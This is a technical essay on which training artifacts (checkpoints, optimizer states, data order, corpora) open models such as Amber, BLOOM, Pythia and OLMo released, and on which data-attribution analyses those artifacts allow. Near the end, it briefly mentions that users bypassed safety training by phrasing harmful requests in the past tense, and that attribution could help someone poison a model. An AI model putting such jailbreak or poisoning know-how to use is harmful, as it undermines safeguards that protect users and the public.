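An Olmo 3 user asked on GitHub how to find out which Wikipedia articles a checkpoint such as step 3,000 had trained on. For the 7B model, that checkpoint had trained on the first 1,536,000 sequences of the shuffled list (3,000 steps × 512 sequences), which contain about 12.6 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of pretraining. If the token files keep sources separate, the user can identify the Wikipedia sequences from the file names. Otherwise, the user has to match the decoded text against Wikipedia articles.

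Finding every training step that used a particular article takes more work, because the user has to search all the token files for copies of it and then look up each matching sequence in the shuffled list.

A published corpus can contain text that the model never trained on. Dolma has about 2.7 trillion tokens, but Ai2 trained the first OLMo on a 2-trillion-token sample. For Olmo 3, Ai2 publishes both the larger pools of source text and the mixes it chose for training, and users need the mixes for attribution. Even then, the 32B model didn't train on about 7 per cent of the pretraining mix, because Ai2 stopped its pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens.

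Other texts appear more than once. By 2.46 trillion tokens, the first OLMo-7B had made a second pass over about 23 per cent of its data, in a new order. In its first stage, OLMo 2 13B trained on 5 trillion tokens from a 3.9-trillion-token corpus, so it also repeated some data. For each model, a user needs the data order for both passes.

The batch size can also differ between similar runs. Ai2 trained versions of the first OLMo-7B on two clusters, one with AMD GPUs and one with 216 NVIDIA GPUs, and Groeneveld and colleagues mention small differences in batch size. The two runs shuffled their data the same way, but because of these differences, the same step number would correspond to different batches in each run.

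## What Amber and BLOOM released

Amber and BLOOM are slightly older than OLMo, and their training records have almost opposite gaps. LLM360, an initiative for fully open language models, released Amber with all of its training data and a weight checkpoint about every 762 steps, but no optimizer states. *BLOOM* (2024), by the BigScience Workshop, describes a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters that hundreds of researchers built together. BigScience published a full training state, but only from step 95,000, near the end of the run, and outsiders can get only part of the training data.

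### Inventory

| Artifact | Amber | BLOOM 176B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 176 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.26 trillion | about 0.34 trillion |
| Weight checkpoints | 360, about 762 steps apart | 21, from step 5,000 to step 93,000 |
| Optimizer states | none | step 95,000 |
| Corpus | 360 files of tokens | a large part, for users who accept an ethical charter |
| Data order | one file for each checkpoint | not recoverable from the public part of the corpus |
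| Logs | loss, gradient norm and evaluations | training metrics |
| Hardware | 224 A100 GPUs | 384 A100 GPUs |

### Amber's 360 chunks

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, describe how they prepared Amber's data. They combined seven sources, shuffled everything together and cut the result into 360 equal chunks. The training program saved the weights after each chunk. The length of a chunk follows from the published settings:

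tokens per chunk = 1,259.13 billion / 360 ≈ 3.5 billion

tokens per step = 2,240 sequences × 2,048 tokens = 4,587,520

steps per chunk ≈ 3.5 billion / 4,587,520 ≈ 762.

The whole run therefore took about 274,000 steps. In *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a team member confirmed that the checkpoints are equally spaced and that each data file belongs to one checkpoint. File 100, for example, contains the data the model was trained on just before checkpoint 100.

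Step numbers calculated this way are approximate. Each row of the files has 2,049 tokens, one more than the sequence length, as in Pythia. If the published total includes these extra tokens, a chunk has 762.0 steps instead of 762.4. The difference adds up to more than 130 steps by the end of the run. Users who need exact step numbers can get them by counting the rows in each file.

Knowing the chunk is enough for many purposes, because Amber's learning rate never changes by more than about 1.3 per cent within a chunk after warmup. The rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve to 3 × 10⁻⁵. SOURCE could use segments as short as a single chunk. The exception is warmup, which covers the first two and a half chunks. The rate rises from near zero to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ within the first chunk.

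Anyone can also download the files without agreeing to a charter, and LLM360 provides a short program that decodes sample sequences from any chunk. Each row has a source label, so a user can pick out the Wikipedia text in a chunk, which is much harder with Pythia's tokens.

### Order within a chunk

LLM360 describes its release as a per-step data sequence, but the file numbers identify only the chunk. To find the exact batch, a user also has to know whether the program read each file's rows in order.

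The rows in Amber's training data do not look randomly mixed. The first 18 rows in the Hugging Face preview all come from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers that makes up only 2.4 per cent of the corpus. The first 5 GB contain only three source labels, but a random mix of that size would contain all seven. LLM360 probably spread each source evenly over the chunks but grouped the rows by source within each file.

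If the program then read each file from top to bottom, every chunk began with about 18 steps of only arXiv papers and later had about 177 consecutive steps of only code, which makes up 23 per cent of the corpus. If the program shuffled the rows first, each batch was a mixture, and the order depends on the shuffling code and its seed. Checking the data loader in LLM360's training code would settle whether the program shuffled the rows.

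Amber's public training logs can be used to check whether the data in each chunk was shuffled or read one source after another. Language models usually have a lower loss on code than on ordinary text, so reading source by source would make the loss jump at the same points in every chunk. A smooth curve would suggest shuffling. The loss curve that Liu, Qiao and colleagues printed has only one point per checkpoint, which is too few to show these jumps.

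### The first checkpoint

Amber's checkpoints run from 0 to 359, but LLM360's documentation doesn't make clear whether checkpoint 0 contains the initial weights. The user jasonrqh asked about this in the discussion *Is ckpt000 the initialized model?* after noticing that the checkpoint produced repetitive phrases instead of pure nonsense. The discussion shows no reply.

Amber's checkpoint 0 was almost certainly saved after the first chunk. It produces English phrases, which untrained weights would not do, and one checkpoint follows each of the 360 chunks, so none of the numbered checkpoints holds the starting weights. The first public weights therefore come from about step 762. Pythia has 11 checkpoints before that point, including one at step 0. To replay Amber's first chunk, a user would have to recreate the initial weights from the seed and the code.

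### Skipped and repeated chunks

Four of the 360 chunks made the loss calculation fail and return NaN ("not a number"). Liu, Qiao and colleagues skipped these chunks and planned to use them later, but they caused the same failure wherever they came in training. The team then trained on the first four chunks a second time to complete the learning-rate schedule. Amber therefore trained on 356 different chunks, four of them twice.

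The paper doesn't identify the skipped chunks, which makes the file numbers harder to interpret. If LLM360 published the chunks as it first cut them, four files contain 14 billion tokens that the final model did not learn from, and the numbers of later files might not match their checkpoints. If LLM360 published the sequence as the model trained on it, the last four files repeat the first four. Comparing files 356 to 359 with files 0 to 3 would show which version LLM360 published.

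Liu, Qiao and colleagues' memorization experiment suggests another test for skipped chunks. They sampled 1,000 sequences from every chunk, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each and measured how many of the next 32 it reproduced. Checkpoints reproduced the most recent data much better than older data. Text from a skipped chunk should not show this advantage at any checkpoint.

For a text in one of the repeated chunks, a user has to add up two effects, one from the first 3,050 steps and one from the last 3,050. The later effect is probably far larger. If the program multiplied weight decay by the full learning rate, weight decay alone shrank the early change to about 1 per cent of its original size by the end of the run, but left more than 99 per cent of the late change. The learning rate was higher at the start, but at most ten times the final rate, which is too little to make up for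 this difference.

The repeats don't affect every model built on Amber. LLM360 fine-tuned AmberSafe, a version with safety training, from checkpoint 355 rather than the final checkpoint. If checkpoint 0 follows the first chunk, checkpoint 355 follows the 356th, the point where the repeats should begin. To explain AmberSafe's behaviour, a user should follow pretraining only up to that checkpoint.

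### The missing optimizer states

Liu, Qiao and colleagues explain in their account of problems during the Amber run that the training program never saved optimizer states. Yet they also list these states among the released artifacts, and LLM360 (2023) wrote when it announced Amber that it collects them regularly during training. The announcement describes the framework that LLM360 intended to use, which Amber did not fully follow.

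In the repository for LLM360's *Amber*, checkpoint 357 has six weight files totaling 27 GB, or four bytes per weight, and no optimizer file. The default download is 13.5 GB, so it stores the final weights at two bytes each. LLM360's current model description lists 360 checkpoints and the full data sequence, but not optimizer states.

The omission also affected the training run itself. Whenever LLM360 resumed from a checkpoint, AdamW's moments started again from zero. After bias correction, the first moment then equals the gradient g of the first new batch, and the second moment equals g². Leaving out weight decay, the first update of each weight is

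−η · g/(|g| + ε) ≈ ±η.

The first step after each restart was unusually large because almost every weight moved by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. In ordinary training, a weight whose gradient is mostly noise moves by only about 23 per cent of that amount, because gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in the first moment. Liu, Qiao and colleagues suspect that the missing states may have caused the four NaN failures, although they also consider numerical precision and data quality as possible causes.

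The restarts also change the attribution formula. Removing one example from the first batch after a restart rarely changes the sign of a weight's gradient, so it hardly changes that update. The example affects training almost entirely through the optimizer's moment estimates, which carry over to the following steps. A program written for an uninterrupted run would miscalculate the example's effect on that first update.

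However, a checkpoint from which LLM360 resumed is almost a full training state, because the correct optimizer moments are zero. With the data order and the position in the schedule, a user could replay the run from that point, provided the logs show which checkpoints these are. At other checkpoints, the user has to rebuild the moments from earlier batches, which takes about an eighth of a data chunk at Amber's β₂ of 0.95.

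A well-funded laboratory could replay a chunk. Liu, Qiao and colleagues report training at 582,400 tokens per second on 224 GPUs. At that speed, each chunk took about 100 minutes, or roughly 370 GPU-hours.

The early checkpoints have a smaller fault. The program trained with 32-bit weights but at first saved them in the 16-bit format bfloat16, until the team corrected this. LLM360 may have later converted the affected checkpoints to 32 bits, so checking whether the last 16 bits of every weight are zero is a more reliable way to identify them than checking file size. The rounding is harmless for TracInCP and SOURCE because it changes a weight of 0.02 by at most 0.00006, a fifth of what one step at the peak learning rate can change.

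If LLM360 resumed from one of these files, training continued from the rounded weights, so they are the right starting point for a replay, even though the run had more precise weights just before the interruption.

### Later LLM360 releases

*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presented K2 Diamond, a 65-billion-parameter model for which LLM360 again paired chunks with checkpoints. The team divided the main stage of training into 360 chunks and a later long-context stage into 20, and saved a checkpoint after each chunk. They also gave every chunk nearly the same mixture of sources, so a difference between two checkpoints is unlikely to come from a change in the mixture.

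Each K2 Diamond checkpoint takes up more than 100 GB, so LLM360 uploaded only 140 of the run's 380, including 120 from the main stage. With batches of 2,040 sequences, those 120 are about 2,800 steps apart, compared with 762 steps for Amber. The list of released artifacts doesn't include optimizer states. The stated size is also consistent with checkpoints that contain only weights, because 65 billion weights need 130 GB at two bytes each, and a full training state would need several times as much.

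LLM360 documented training problems much better for K2 Diamond than it had for Amber. K2 Diamond had two severe loss spikes, and each time the team let training continue for a few steps before returning to an earlier checkpoint. The team later published the checkpoints from those steps in separate repositories, so users can tell the abandoned steps from the ones that led to the final model. To reconstruct the data order, users also need to find out from the incident logs whether the restarted run repeated or skipped the batches around each spike.

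The next model, with 70 billion parameters, shows why a planned schedule isn't enough. The K2 Team (2025) reports in *K2-V2* that it planned a cosine decay of the learning rate to zero over 1.25 million steps. It saw training stagnate once the rate fell below 1 per cent of its peak, so it held the rate at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ from then on. If the planned curve covered the whole run, this changed the rate for about the last 80,000 steps. Someone who used the original plan would conclude that the final texts had almost no direct effect. The team promises the full training history and complete training data, which should allow users to correct for such changes.

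### BLOOM's weight checkpoints

In its model description, BigScience announced intermediate checkpoints every 5,000 steps. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), the description of the checkpoint repository, gives the full list: 18 checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 90,000, and three more at steps 91,000, 92,000 and 93,000.

BLOOM's listed checkpoints are enough for methods that use only a handful, but they are far apart. The intervals average roughly 18 billion tokens, or about 5 per cent of the run, compared with 3.5 billion tokens for Amber. The list also has no checkpoints from before step 5,000.

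For some of the smaller BLOOM models, the first checkpoint comes earlier in training, but the checkpoints are much further apart. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, BigScience's *BLOOM LM* description lists checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and then every 100,000 steps up to 600,000. For the 560-million-parameter model, the user TingchenFu reported in the discussions of BigScience's *bloom-560m-intermediate* that something might be wrong with the checkpoints at steps 500,000 and 600,000. As with the faulty Pythia files, users should compare the weights from different steps before relying on them.

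### BLOOM's optimizer states

BigScience saved full training states but published very few of them. Each full state was 2.3 TB, compared with 329 GB for the 16-bit weights (BigScience, 2022), so releasing one for each of the 21 weight checkpoints would have required about 48 TB of storage.

BigScience released the only public optimizer state for the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model because a user asked for it. In *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B*, mayank31398 wanted to continue training the model and asked where to find its original optimizer. In 2022, a team member uploaded the state from step 95,000, the version BigScience was then running on its public inference service, and offered to provide earlier steps on request. The repository, BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states*, holds 2.51 TB and still contains only step 95,000. Researchers who need another state would have to find out whether BigScience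 kept it and would still upload it.

The state suits mayank31398's purpose. A user can load the weights and moments together and continue training without the disturbance that Amber's restarts caused.

The state from step 95,000 is much less useful for following the original run. All 21 public weight checkpoints come from earlier steps, so a user who continued from it would have no later checkpoint to compare the result with. If step 95,000 is the final model, as its use on the inference service suggests, the original run has no later steps to replay. A state from step 90,000 would have been more useful for attribution, because a user could check each part of a replay against the public weights at steps 91,000, 92,000 and 93,000.

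The 7.1-billion-parameter model comes closer to this. BigScience's *bloom-7b1-optimizer-states* contains states from steps 325,750 and 337,500. They are the only pair of BLOOM optimizer states that would let a user with the right batches train for 11,750 steps from the earlier state and compare both the weights and the moments with the later one.

Loading the large state takes some work. BigScience's training software, Megatron-DeepSpeed, spread one copy of the model over 48 GPUs by dividing the layers into groups and splitting the calculations inside each group among several GPUs. The weights in the ordinary download are arranged differently, so to match each moment to its weight, a user has to load the state in its original layout or merge the pieces first.

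### Access to the ROOTS corpus

BLOOM trained on ROOTS, a 1.6 TB text corpus in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how BigScience assembled it from 498 datasets. About 62 per cent of the text comes from sources that participants chose and documented, and the rest comes from a filtered web crawl called OSCAR.

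BigScience released a large subset of ROOTS, which Laurençon and colleagues call preliminary. Users must commit to BigScience's ethical charter to get access. The team also published the programs it used to collect, clean and inspect the data. The documents share a format that includes information tracing each one to its original source. Users can therefore study the effect of a source or a language more easily with the accessible texts than with Pythia's unlabelled tokens.

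Users can rebuild some of the missing parts with the published programs, but probably not exactly. Web pages are the easiest to rebuild because BigScience took them from 18 dated snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Other datasets came from many hosts and may have changed since. Participants also chose a separate sequence of cleaning steps for each crowdsourced dataset, which a user would have to repeat in the same order.

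The BLOOM team's description of what it intended to do can be misleading, because a bug made the program that prepared the GitHub code keep only files with GPL licences, one family of open-source licences. Someone who rebuilt the code collection without this bug would include many files that BLOOM was never trained on, and could give them plausible-looking influence scores.

### Rebuilding BLOOM's data order

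Liu, Qiao and colleagues compare open models in a table that marks BLOOM's data order as reproducible and Amber's optimizer states as available. Users should check the files before relying on the table.

The state at step 95,000 may well contain the seed and the number of sequences read, since the program needs both to resume training. But the seed alone won't recover the training order from the public data, because Megatron-DeepSpeed builds on NVIDIA's Megatron software, whose shuffle depends on the complete list of documents. Even one missing document could move the others to different steps.

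BigScience published its training metrics through TensorBoard, a program for plotting them. A sudden break in the curves may indicate a restart, but metrics such as the loss don't identify the texts in a batch.

Index files from the original run would work much better than the seed, because a user wouldn't need the missing texts to reproduce the shuffle. With the sequence boundaries, the batch size at each step and the restart positions, the user could trace a document from the accessible part of ROOTS to its steps. The user would otherwise need only a list that matches each public document to its number in the original token files. Since index files contain only numbers, a developer can release them even when licences or privacy prevent it from publishing the whole corpus.

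Without such files, a user can find a text in the public part of ROOTS but can't tell whether BLOOM trained on it before step 5,000 or after step 90,000. For Amber, the number of the file containing a text narrows its place in training to about 762 steps, if the files are numbered in training order.

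## Which analyses each omission rules out

Besides trajectory attribution, researchers study how data shaped a model during training by resuming a run with changed data, or by comparing how well the model predicts texts before and after training on them. The table shows what each analysis needs from a release. An analysis fails without a required artifact. If an artifact is replaceable, the table gives the drawback of using a substitute.

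| Analysis | Intermediate weights | Optimizer state | Learning rates | Data order | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient tracing over checkpoints (TracInCP) | required | not needed | replaceable: checkpoints get the wrong weight | not needed | required |
| Segment-based unrolling (SOURCE) | required | not needed | replaceable: effects fade at the wrong speed | replaceable: scores are averages over positions | required |
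| Exact unrolling of a short stretch of the original run | required | required | required | required | required for those steps |
| In-run valuation for a new query | not needed after step 0 | not needed | required | required | required |
| Resuming with a document added | required | replaceable: unstable first steps | replaceable: different rate of forgetting | replaceable: the model may have seen the new batches | replaceable: the kind of data may change |
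| Resuming with a document removed | required | replaceable: unstable first steps | required | required | required |
| Causal estimates from data order, without gradients | required | not needed | not needed | required | a sample is enough |

The row for in-run valuation describes an outsider with a new query, who has to repeat the whole run from its starting weights.

### No intermediate weights

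If a release includes only the final weights, users can either apply influence functions, which ignore the path of training, or rerun the training in full, which requires recreating the starting weights. All four releases include intermediate weights, but these can still be too far apart.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) investigates which texts cause a language model to develop induction heads, using Pythia models. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, so after the sequence A B … A they make B more likely. These heads form quickly, and Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart to capture the change. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head formed within the first 800 training steps, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

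Chen and colleagues therefore trained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch with the official settings, data order and seeds, and saved the weights more often. They scored each text z with an influence function restricted to θₕ, the weights of one head:

score(z) = −∇f(θₕ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θₕ).

Here f measures how strongly the head performs its function on artificial sequences, and Hₕ is the Hessian for that head's weights alone. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training should increase f.

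The formula assumes that training has converged, which is far from true in the first thousand steps, so Chen and colleagues tested the scores directly. For the 70-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from the first 1,000 steps, selected the top 100,000, and repeated the training with the gradients of those sequences masked. Everything else in the batches stayed in place, so one run measured the leave-one-out effect of the whole group. The head formed later or more weakly, whereas masking the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. Adding copies of the selected sequences made the head form sooner. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without these changes, so the selected sequences mainly affected when the heads formed.

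Retraining made up for the missing checkpoints, but it is practical only for small models. Training and evaluation together took about 800 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues also computed scores for OLMo 2 1B and 7B, but did not retrain those models, so the scores remain untested.

The same question would be harder to study in Amber or BLOOM. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model formed its induction head within about 2.1 billion tokens, while Amber's first public checkpoint comes after about 3.5 billion. If Amber developed at a similar pace, its induction heads had already formed by then. BLOOM's first public checkpoint is from step 5,000.

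### No optimizer state

Without Adam's moments, users can't differentiate exactly through the original training steps unless they start where the moments were zero, such as at step 0 or after one of Amber's restarts. They can still run TracInCP and SOURCE, and estimate effects from the data order. They can also resume training with the moments reset to zero, though this has some drawbacks.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used the original states to resume training OLMo 1B and 7B from three points in pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule each time, then inserted passages the model could not have seen before, about invented subjects such as a government of Mars.

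GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages. A third of them appeared ten times in the same words, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different words, and the rest appeared once. Chang and colleagues inserted each passage at the start of a training sequence and removed the same number of tokens from the end, leaving the rest of the batch unchanged. After 1,000 steps, they continued training without insertions for another 1,500, using the public data order to choose batches that none of the checkpoints had trained on.

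They measured learning by the probability that the model gave to a phrase from the passage or to one that followed from it:

gain = log p(phrase, θ_peak) − log p(phrase, θₛ).

θₛ are the weights just before the step with the passage, and θ_peak are the weights within the next 50 steps that give the phrase its highest probability. The peak comes after a delay because of Adam's first moment, from which a gradient has almost vanished after 50 steps.

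Each exposure raised the probability at once, and the gain then faded until the next exposure. The 7B model gained more per exposure than the 1B model, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. When the middle 7B checkpoint was trained on passages repeated word for word, each tenfold increase in steps removed about a quarter of the gain. If this trend continued, the gain would disappear after about 25,000 steps, or 100 billion tokens, though this is a long extrapolation from runs of 2,500 steps.

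Chang and colleagues compared the model before and after the insertion. To isolate the effect of one real document, a user would resume the run twice, once with the document and once without it, and compare the results.

A further experiment, with smaller batches, started with empty optimizer moments. The first steps were unstable, but training soon settled and the general pattern was the same. Someone who wants to add documents to Amber could therefore let training settle before adding them. This doesn't help with a document that the original run used just after the checkpoint, because its effect falls in the unstable period.

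In Ai2's *Studying how models learn* (2025), Minjoon Seo, one of the researchers, says that no "sufficiently good" language model other than OLMo comes with its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Amber, which is about the size of OLMo-7B, has both but lacks the optimizer states that the main experiments used. Some of OLMo's optimizer states may no longer be available.

BLOOM's public state from step 95,000 is enough for adding a document, but not for removing one from the original run.

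Exact unrolling is more demanding than either experiment because it has to repeat the original training steps. The calculations by Quirke and colleagues cover fine-tuning, and those in *MathaMAGICal* cover models that the researchers trained themselves. Pythia-1B's released files should be enough to try exact unrolling on original pretraining steps. Early steps are the easiest to check against published states, but their derivatives may be unusable. It is safer to unroll 100 steps from a later state, then continue the replay for another 900 steps and compare the result with the next published state.

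### No learning-rate schedule

Exact unrolling and in-run valuation fail without the original learning rates. TracInCP and SOURCE still produce scores from assumed rates, but give some parts of training too much weight and others too little. All four releases include a schedule, although the planned schedule doesn't always match the actual run.

The learning-rate schedule also matters for interpreting experiments that don't use it in a formula. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the late 7B checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly than the two earlier ones. A tenfold increase in steps removed 20 per cent of its gain, compared with 25 or 26 per cent for the others. But the late checkpoint resumed at a learning rate of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the early one at 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, so later updates disturbed the late model less. When all three trained at the same constant rate, the late checkpoint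 forgot slightly faster than the others. Without the schedule, a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of the learning rate for an improvement in the model's memory.

### No data order

Without the data order, users can't unroll the original training steps exactly, remove a document from the step that used it, or compare texts by when the model trained on them. SOURCE can only average over a document's possible positions in that order, while TracInCP is unaffected. BLOOM's release lacks the data order, and Amber's has a milder version of the same problem.

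Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the data order to measure how well Pythia memorized its training texts. Their method needs only the probabilities that the checkpoints assign to a sample of texts, not gradients or optimizer states. It comes from economics, where researchers compare how a group changes after a new policy with how an unaffected group changes over the same period.

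Let Y_c(g) be the average log-likelihood, under checkpoint c, of texts that the model trained on in interval g. Let Y_c(∞) be the same average for held-out texts, which it never trained on. The estimated effect of training on the texts from interval g is

effect = [Y_c(g) − Y_g₋₁(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_g₋₁(∞)],

where g − 1 is the last checkpoint before the interval. For example, suppose the average for the training texts rises from −6,000 to −5,880, while the average for the held-out texts rises from −6,050 to −5,950. The training texts improved by 120 and the others by 100, so the estimated effect is 20. The method assumes that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. This is plausible if the developer shuffled the data at random and the held-out texts come from similar sources.

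Lesci and colleagues studied models during their first pass over the deduplicated Pile. They evaluated about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they had to treat 1,000 batches as if the model had trained on them all at once. Their estimate of the immediate effect of training on a text therefore mixes texts seen just before the checkpoint with texts whose effect had almost 1,000 steps to fade.

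Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The immediate effect followed the learning rate and was larger early in training. By the end of the first pass, however, memorization was strongest for the most recent texts. The original Pythia study had found that a text's position made no difference. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two studies used different measures and statistics.

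On average, memorization in Pythia levelled off after about 25,000 steps, which is a reason to doubt that the straight line in the OLMo study continues to zero. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the OLMo study used invented passages and batches with twice as many tokens, and had no held-out group.

The method estimates the average effect of a group of texts on the model's ability to predict those same texts. It can't identify which single document mattered or explain the model's answer to an unrelated question, so it doesn't replace attribution. It also depends on having the correct data order. For pythia-2.8b-deduped, whose documented order is very probably wrong, the estimates would probably be too close to zero.

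Amber's chunks are shorter than the intervals in this study, so its release should support the same analysis if the file numbers match the order of training. BLOOM's release does not support this analysis.

### No corpus

No method can score a text that the user doesn't have. If only part of the corpus is public, as with BLOOM, TracInCP and SOURCE can rank the texts in that part, but the most influential text may be in the rest. The user therefore can't conclude that the top-ranked public text was the main cause of the model's behaviour.

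Causal estimates are less sensitive to missing texts because they need only a random sample from each interval and held-out texts from similar sources. If BigScience published its index files, users could estimate how well BLOOM has memorized documents from the public part of ROOTS. The result would apply to the whole corpus only if the public part resembled the rest.

A user can add a document to a resumed run without the original corpus by filling the batches with other text. But if that text differs much from the original, the model also adapts to the change, which may speed up forgetting. Without the corpus, the user can't be sure that the model has never seen the added document.

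### What openness standards ask for

Two standards define what a developer must release for a model to count as open. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the complete training code and detailed information about the data. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) has three classes, with the top one requiring the most.

| Artifact | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Model Openness Framework, top class |
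|---|---|---|
| Intermediate weights | an example of what a release "might include" | required from "key intermediate stages" |
| Optimizer states | the final state, as an example | required from the end and from "key intermediate stages" |
| Learning-rate schedule | part of the required training code and settings | part of the training code |
| Data order | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Seeds | not mentioned | not mentioned |
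| Training texts | a full description, and a list of obtainable data | required, under any licence |
| Logs | not mentioned | required |

The definition requires data information detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to adapt a model or train a similar one, but it isn't enough to explain how individual texts affected a particular model.

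The Open Source Initiative's definition may still cover the data order indirectly. The code it requires must include the "arguments and settings used", which would normally contain the shuffling seed. With that seed and all the data, users could try to recompute the order. An earlier draft, version 0.0.8, had the same wording on checkpoints and optimizer states but didn't list training settings among the code. *Training data access*, a post in the initiative's forum, had suggested studying the first OLMo release, which offered a fuller model for the definition.

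The framework's specification requires more but leaves important terms undefined. It doesn't define how many stages count as "key" or how far apart they may be, so two checkpoints might be enough. It counts tokenized data as part of the dataset, which would include Pythia's files in training order. But a developer could also comply by publishing the tokens in their original, unshuffled order.

LF AI & Data also requires the final optimizer state "when applicable", even for the lowest class, although the sentence before that requirement says only that developers should include it. On a strict reading, Amber qualifies for no class because LLM360 never saved optimizer states. The final optimizer state helps only with further training, yet a release with that state and the final weights could qualify for the lowest class while supporting far fewer analyses than Amber.

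Whether a model counts as open can also depend more on its licence than on the contents of the release. *The Model Openness Framework* doesn't count BLOOM as open because its licence restricts how people may use the model. That restriction doesn't affect whether BLOOM's training record is complete.

Other ratings have similar gaps. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for LLM360's Amber covers the 360 checkpoints, the data and the training code, but has no field for optimizer states or data order. A researcher who relied on the entry would not learn that training cannot be replayed exactly from most of Amber's checkpoints.

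### The case for studying training

In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research should explain how a model came to behave as it does instead of only correcting the finished model. They call the usual approach "fix it in post", after the film-making practice of leaving problems to be fixed after shooting. One of their examples is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly produced white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but not the bias in the model.

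One proposal sets out three tests of whether researchers understand training. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before the run ends, intervene if training is heading in a bad direction, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. They can already predict loss using scaling laws, which relate it to model size and training compute. Prediction is much less developed for abilities, biases and safety.

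Researchers can also misunderstand how a model works if they study only the finished version. Biderman and colleagues describe neurons that respond to only one class of image or text. Studying these neurons once seemed a promising way to understand a network, but later work found that they harmed its performance and were left over from early training. Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to discover how such features arose.

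Biderman and colleagues accept that companies can improve models by trial and error, without a theory of training, but argue that such fixes are fragile and may not carry over to the next model. For example, users have got around safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They also accept that safety teams can't wait for a full theory, and see the study of training as an addition to current safeguards.

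The argument gives a good reason to publish checkpoints and data. The case for publishing optimizer states is weaker, because most of the cited studies of training didn't need them. Even a complete release of one training run can't show whether a finding depends on the random seed. Researchers need several runs for that, such as those in PolyPythias.

Biderman and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse a text's average effect over reshuffled training runs with its effect in the actual run. Measuring the average effect requires much less from a release, because researchers can train their own models.

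Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, want developers to use attribution to choose data for future training. They point out that texts that helped a model learn something may be of little use once the model has learned it, so the most influential past texts aren't always the best ones to add. They think attribution should identify general properties of useful data, and should have to outperform selection methods that need less compute when both are given the same total budget.

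In the main example, researchers tried to make a Pythia-160M model less toxic by using EK-FAC influence functions to find the training texts behind its toxic output. Dropping the top half of the documents reduced toxicity by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Targeting individual tokens during training worked much better, reducing toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

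This success came from a method that doesn't need a record of the whole run. Matlin and colleagues leave open which decisions require trajectory estimates. So the case for publishing full training states to help choose future data is still weak. The case is stronger for investigating a fault in a particular released model.

### Reasons for releasing less

For large models such as BLOOM and K2 Diamond, the weights, optimizer states and corpus are expensive to store. The schedule, the logs and an index file for the data order are small by comparison, so storage cost is a poor reason to withhold them.

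Copyright mainly affects the corpus. All Things Open explains that exceptions in European Union law let developers train on copyrighted texts but not redistribute them. A rule requiring every open model to publish its data could therefore force developers to break the law or use much smaller datasets. It would also exclude models trained on private data, such as medical records. *The Model Openness Framework* notes that developers withhold data more often than any other part of a release.

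This is a good argument against requiring every developer to publish the corpus, but it doesn't apply to index files. A developer could publish those with the document boundaries and a list of sources, although the list might still reveal private or commercially sensitive information.

Intermediate checkpoints raise a separate privacy problem. Lesci and colleagues found that models memorized many texts at first and then largely forgot them. An early checkpoint may therefore reproduce personal information that the final model does not. Developers could reduce this risk by removing such information before training, which would also protect the final model.

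The misuse argument concerns the results of attribution. Matlin and colleagues warn that a map from data to abilities could help someone poison a model or concentrate harmful skills in it. For example, Quirke and colleagues' biosecurity experiment produced token scores that could be used to select dangerous training data instead of filtering it out, and the team chose not to release the final artifacts.

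Developers can't withdraw a training record once others have copied it, so this risk deserves attention before a release. Withholding optimizer states or the data order does little to reduce the risk, because anyone with the weights and the texts can already compute influence functions. Removing dangerous material from the public corpus, or restricting access to it, addresses the risk more directly, but users then can't trace the model's behaviour to those texts.
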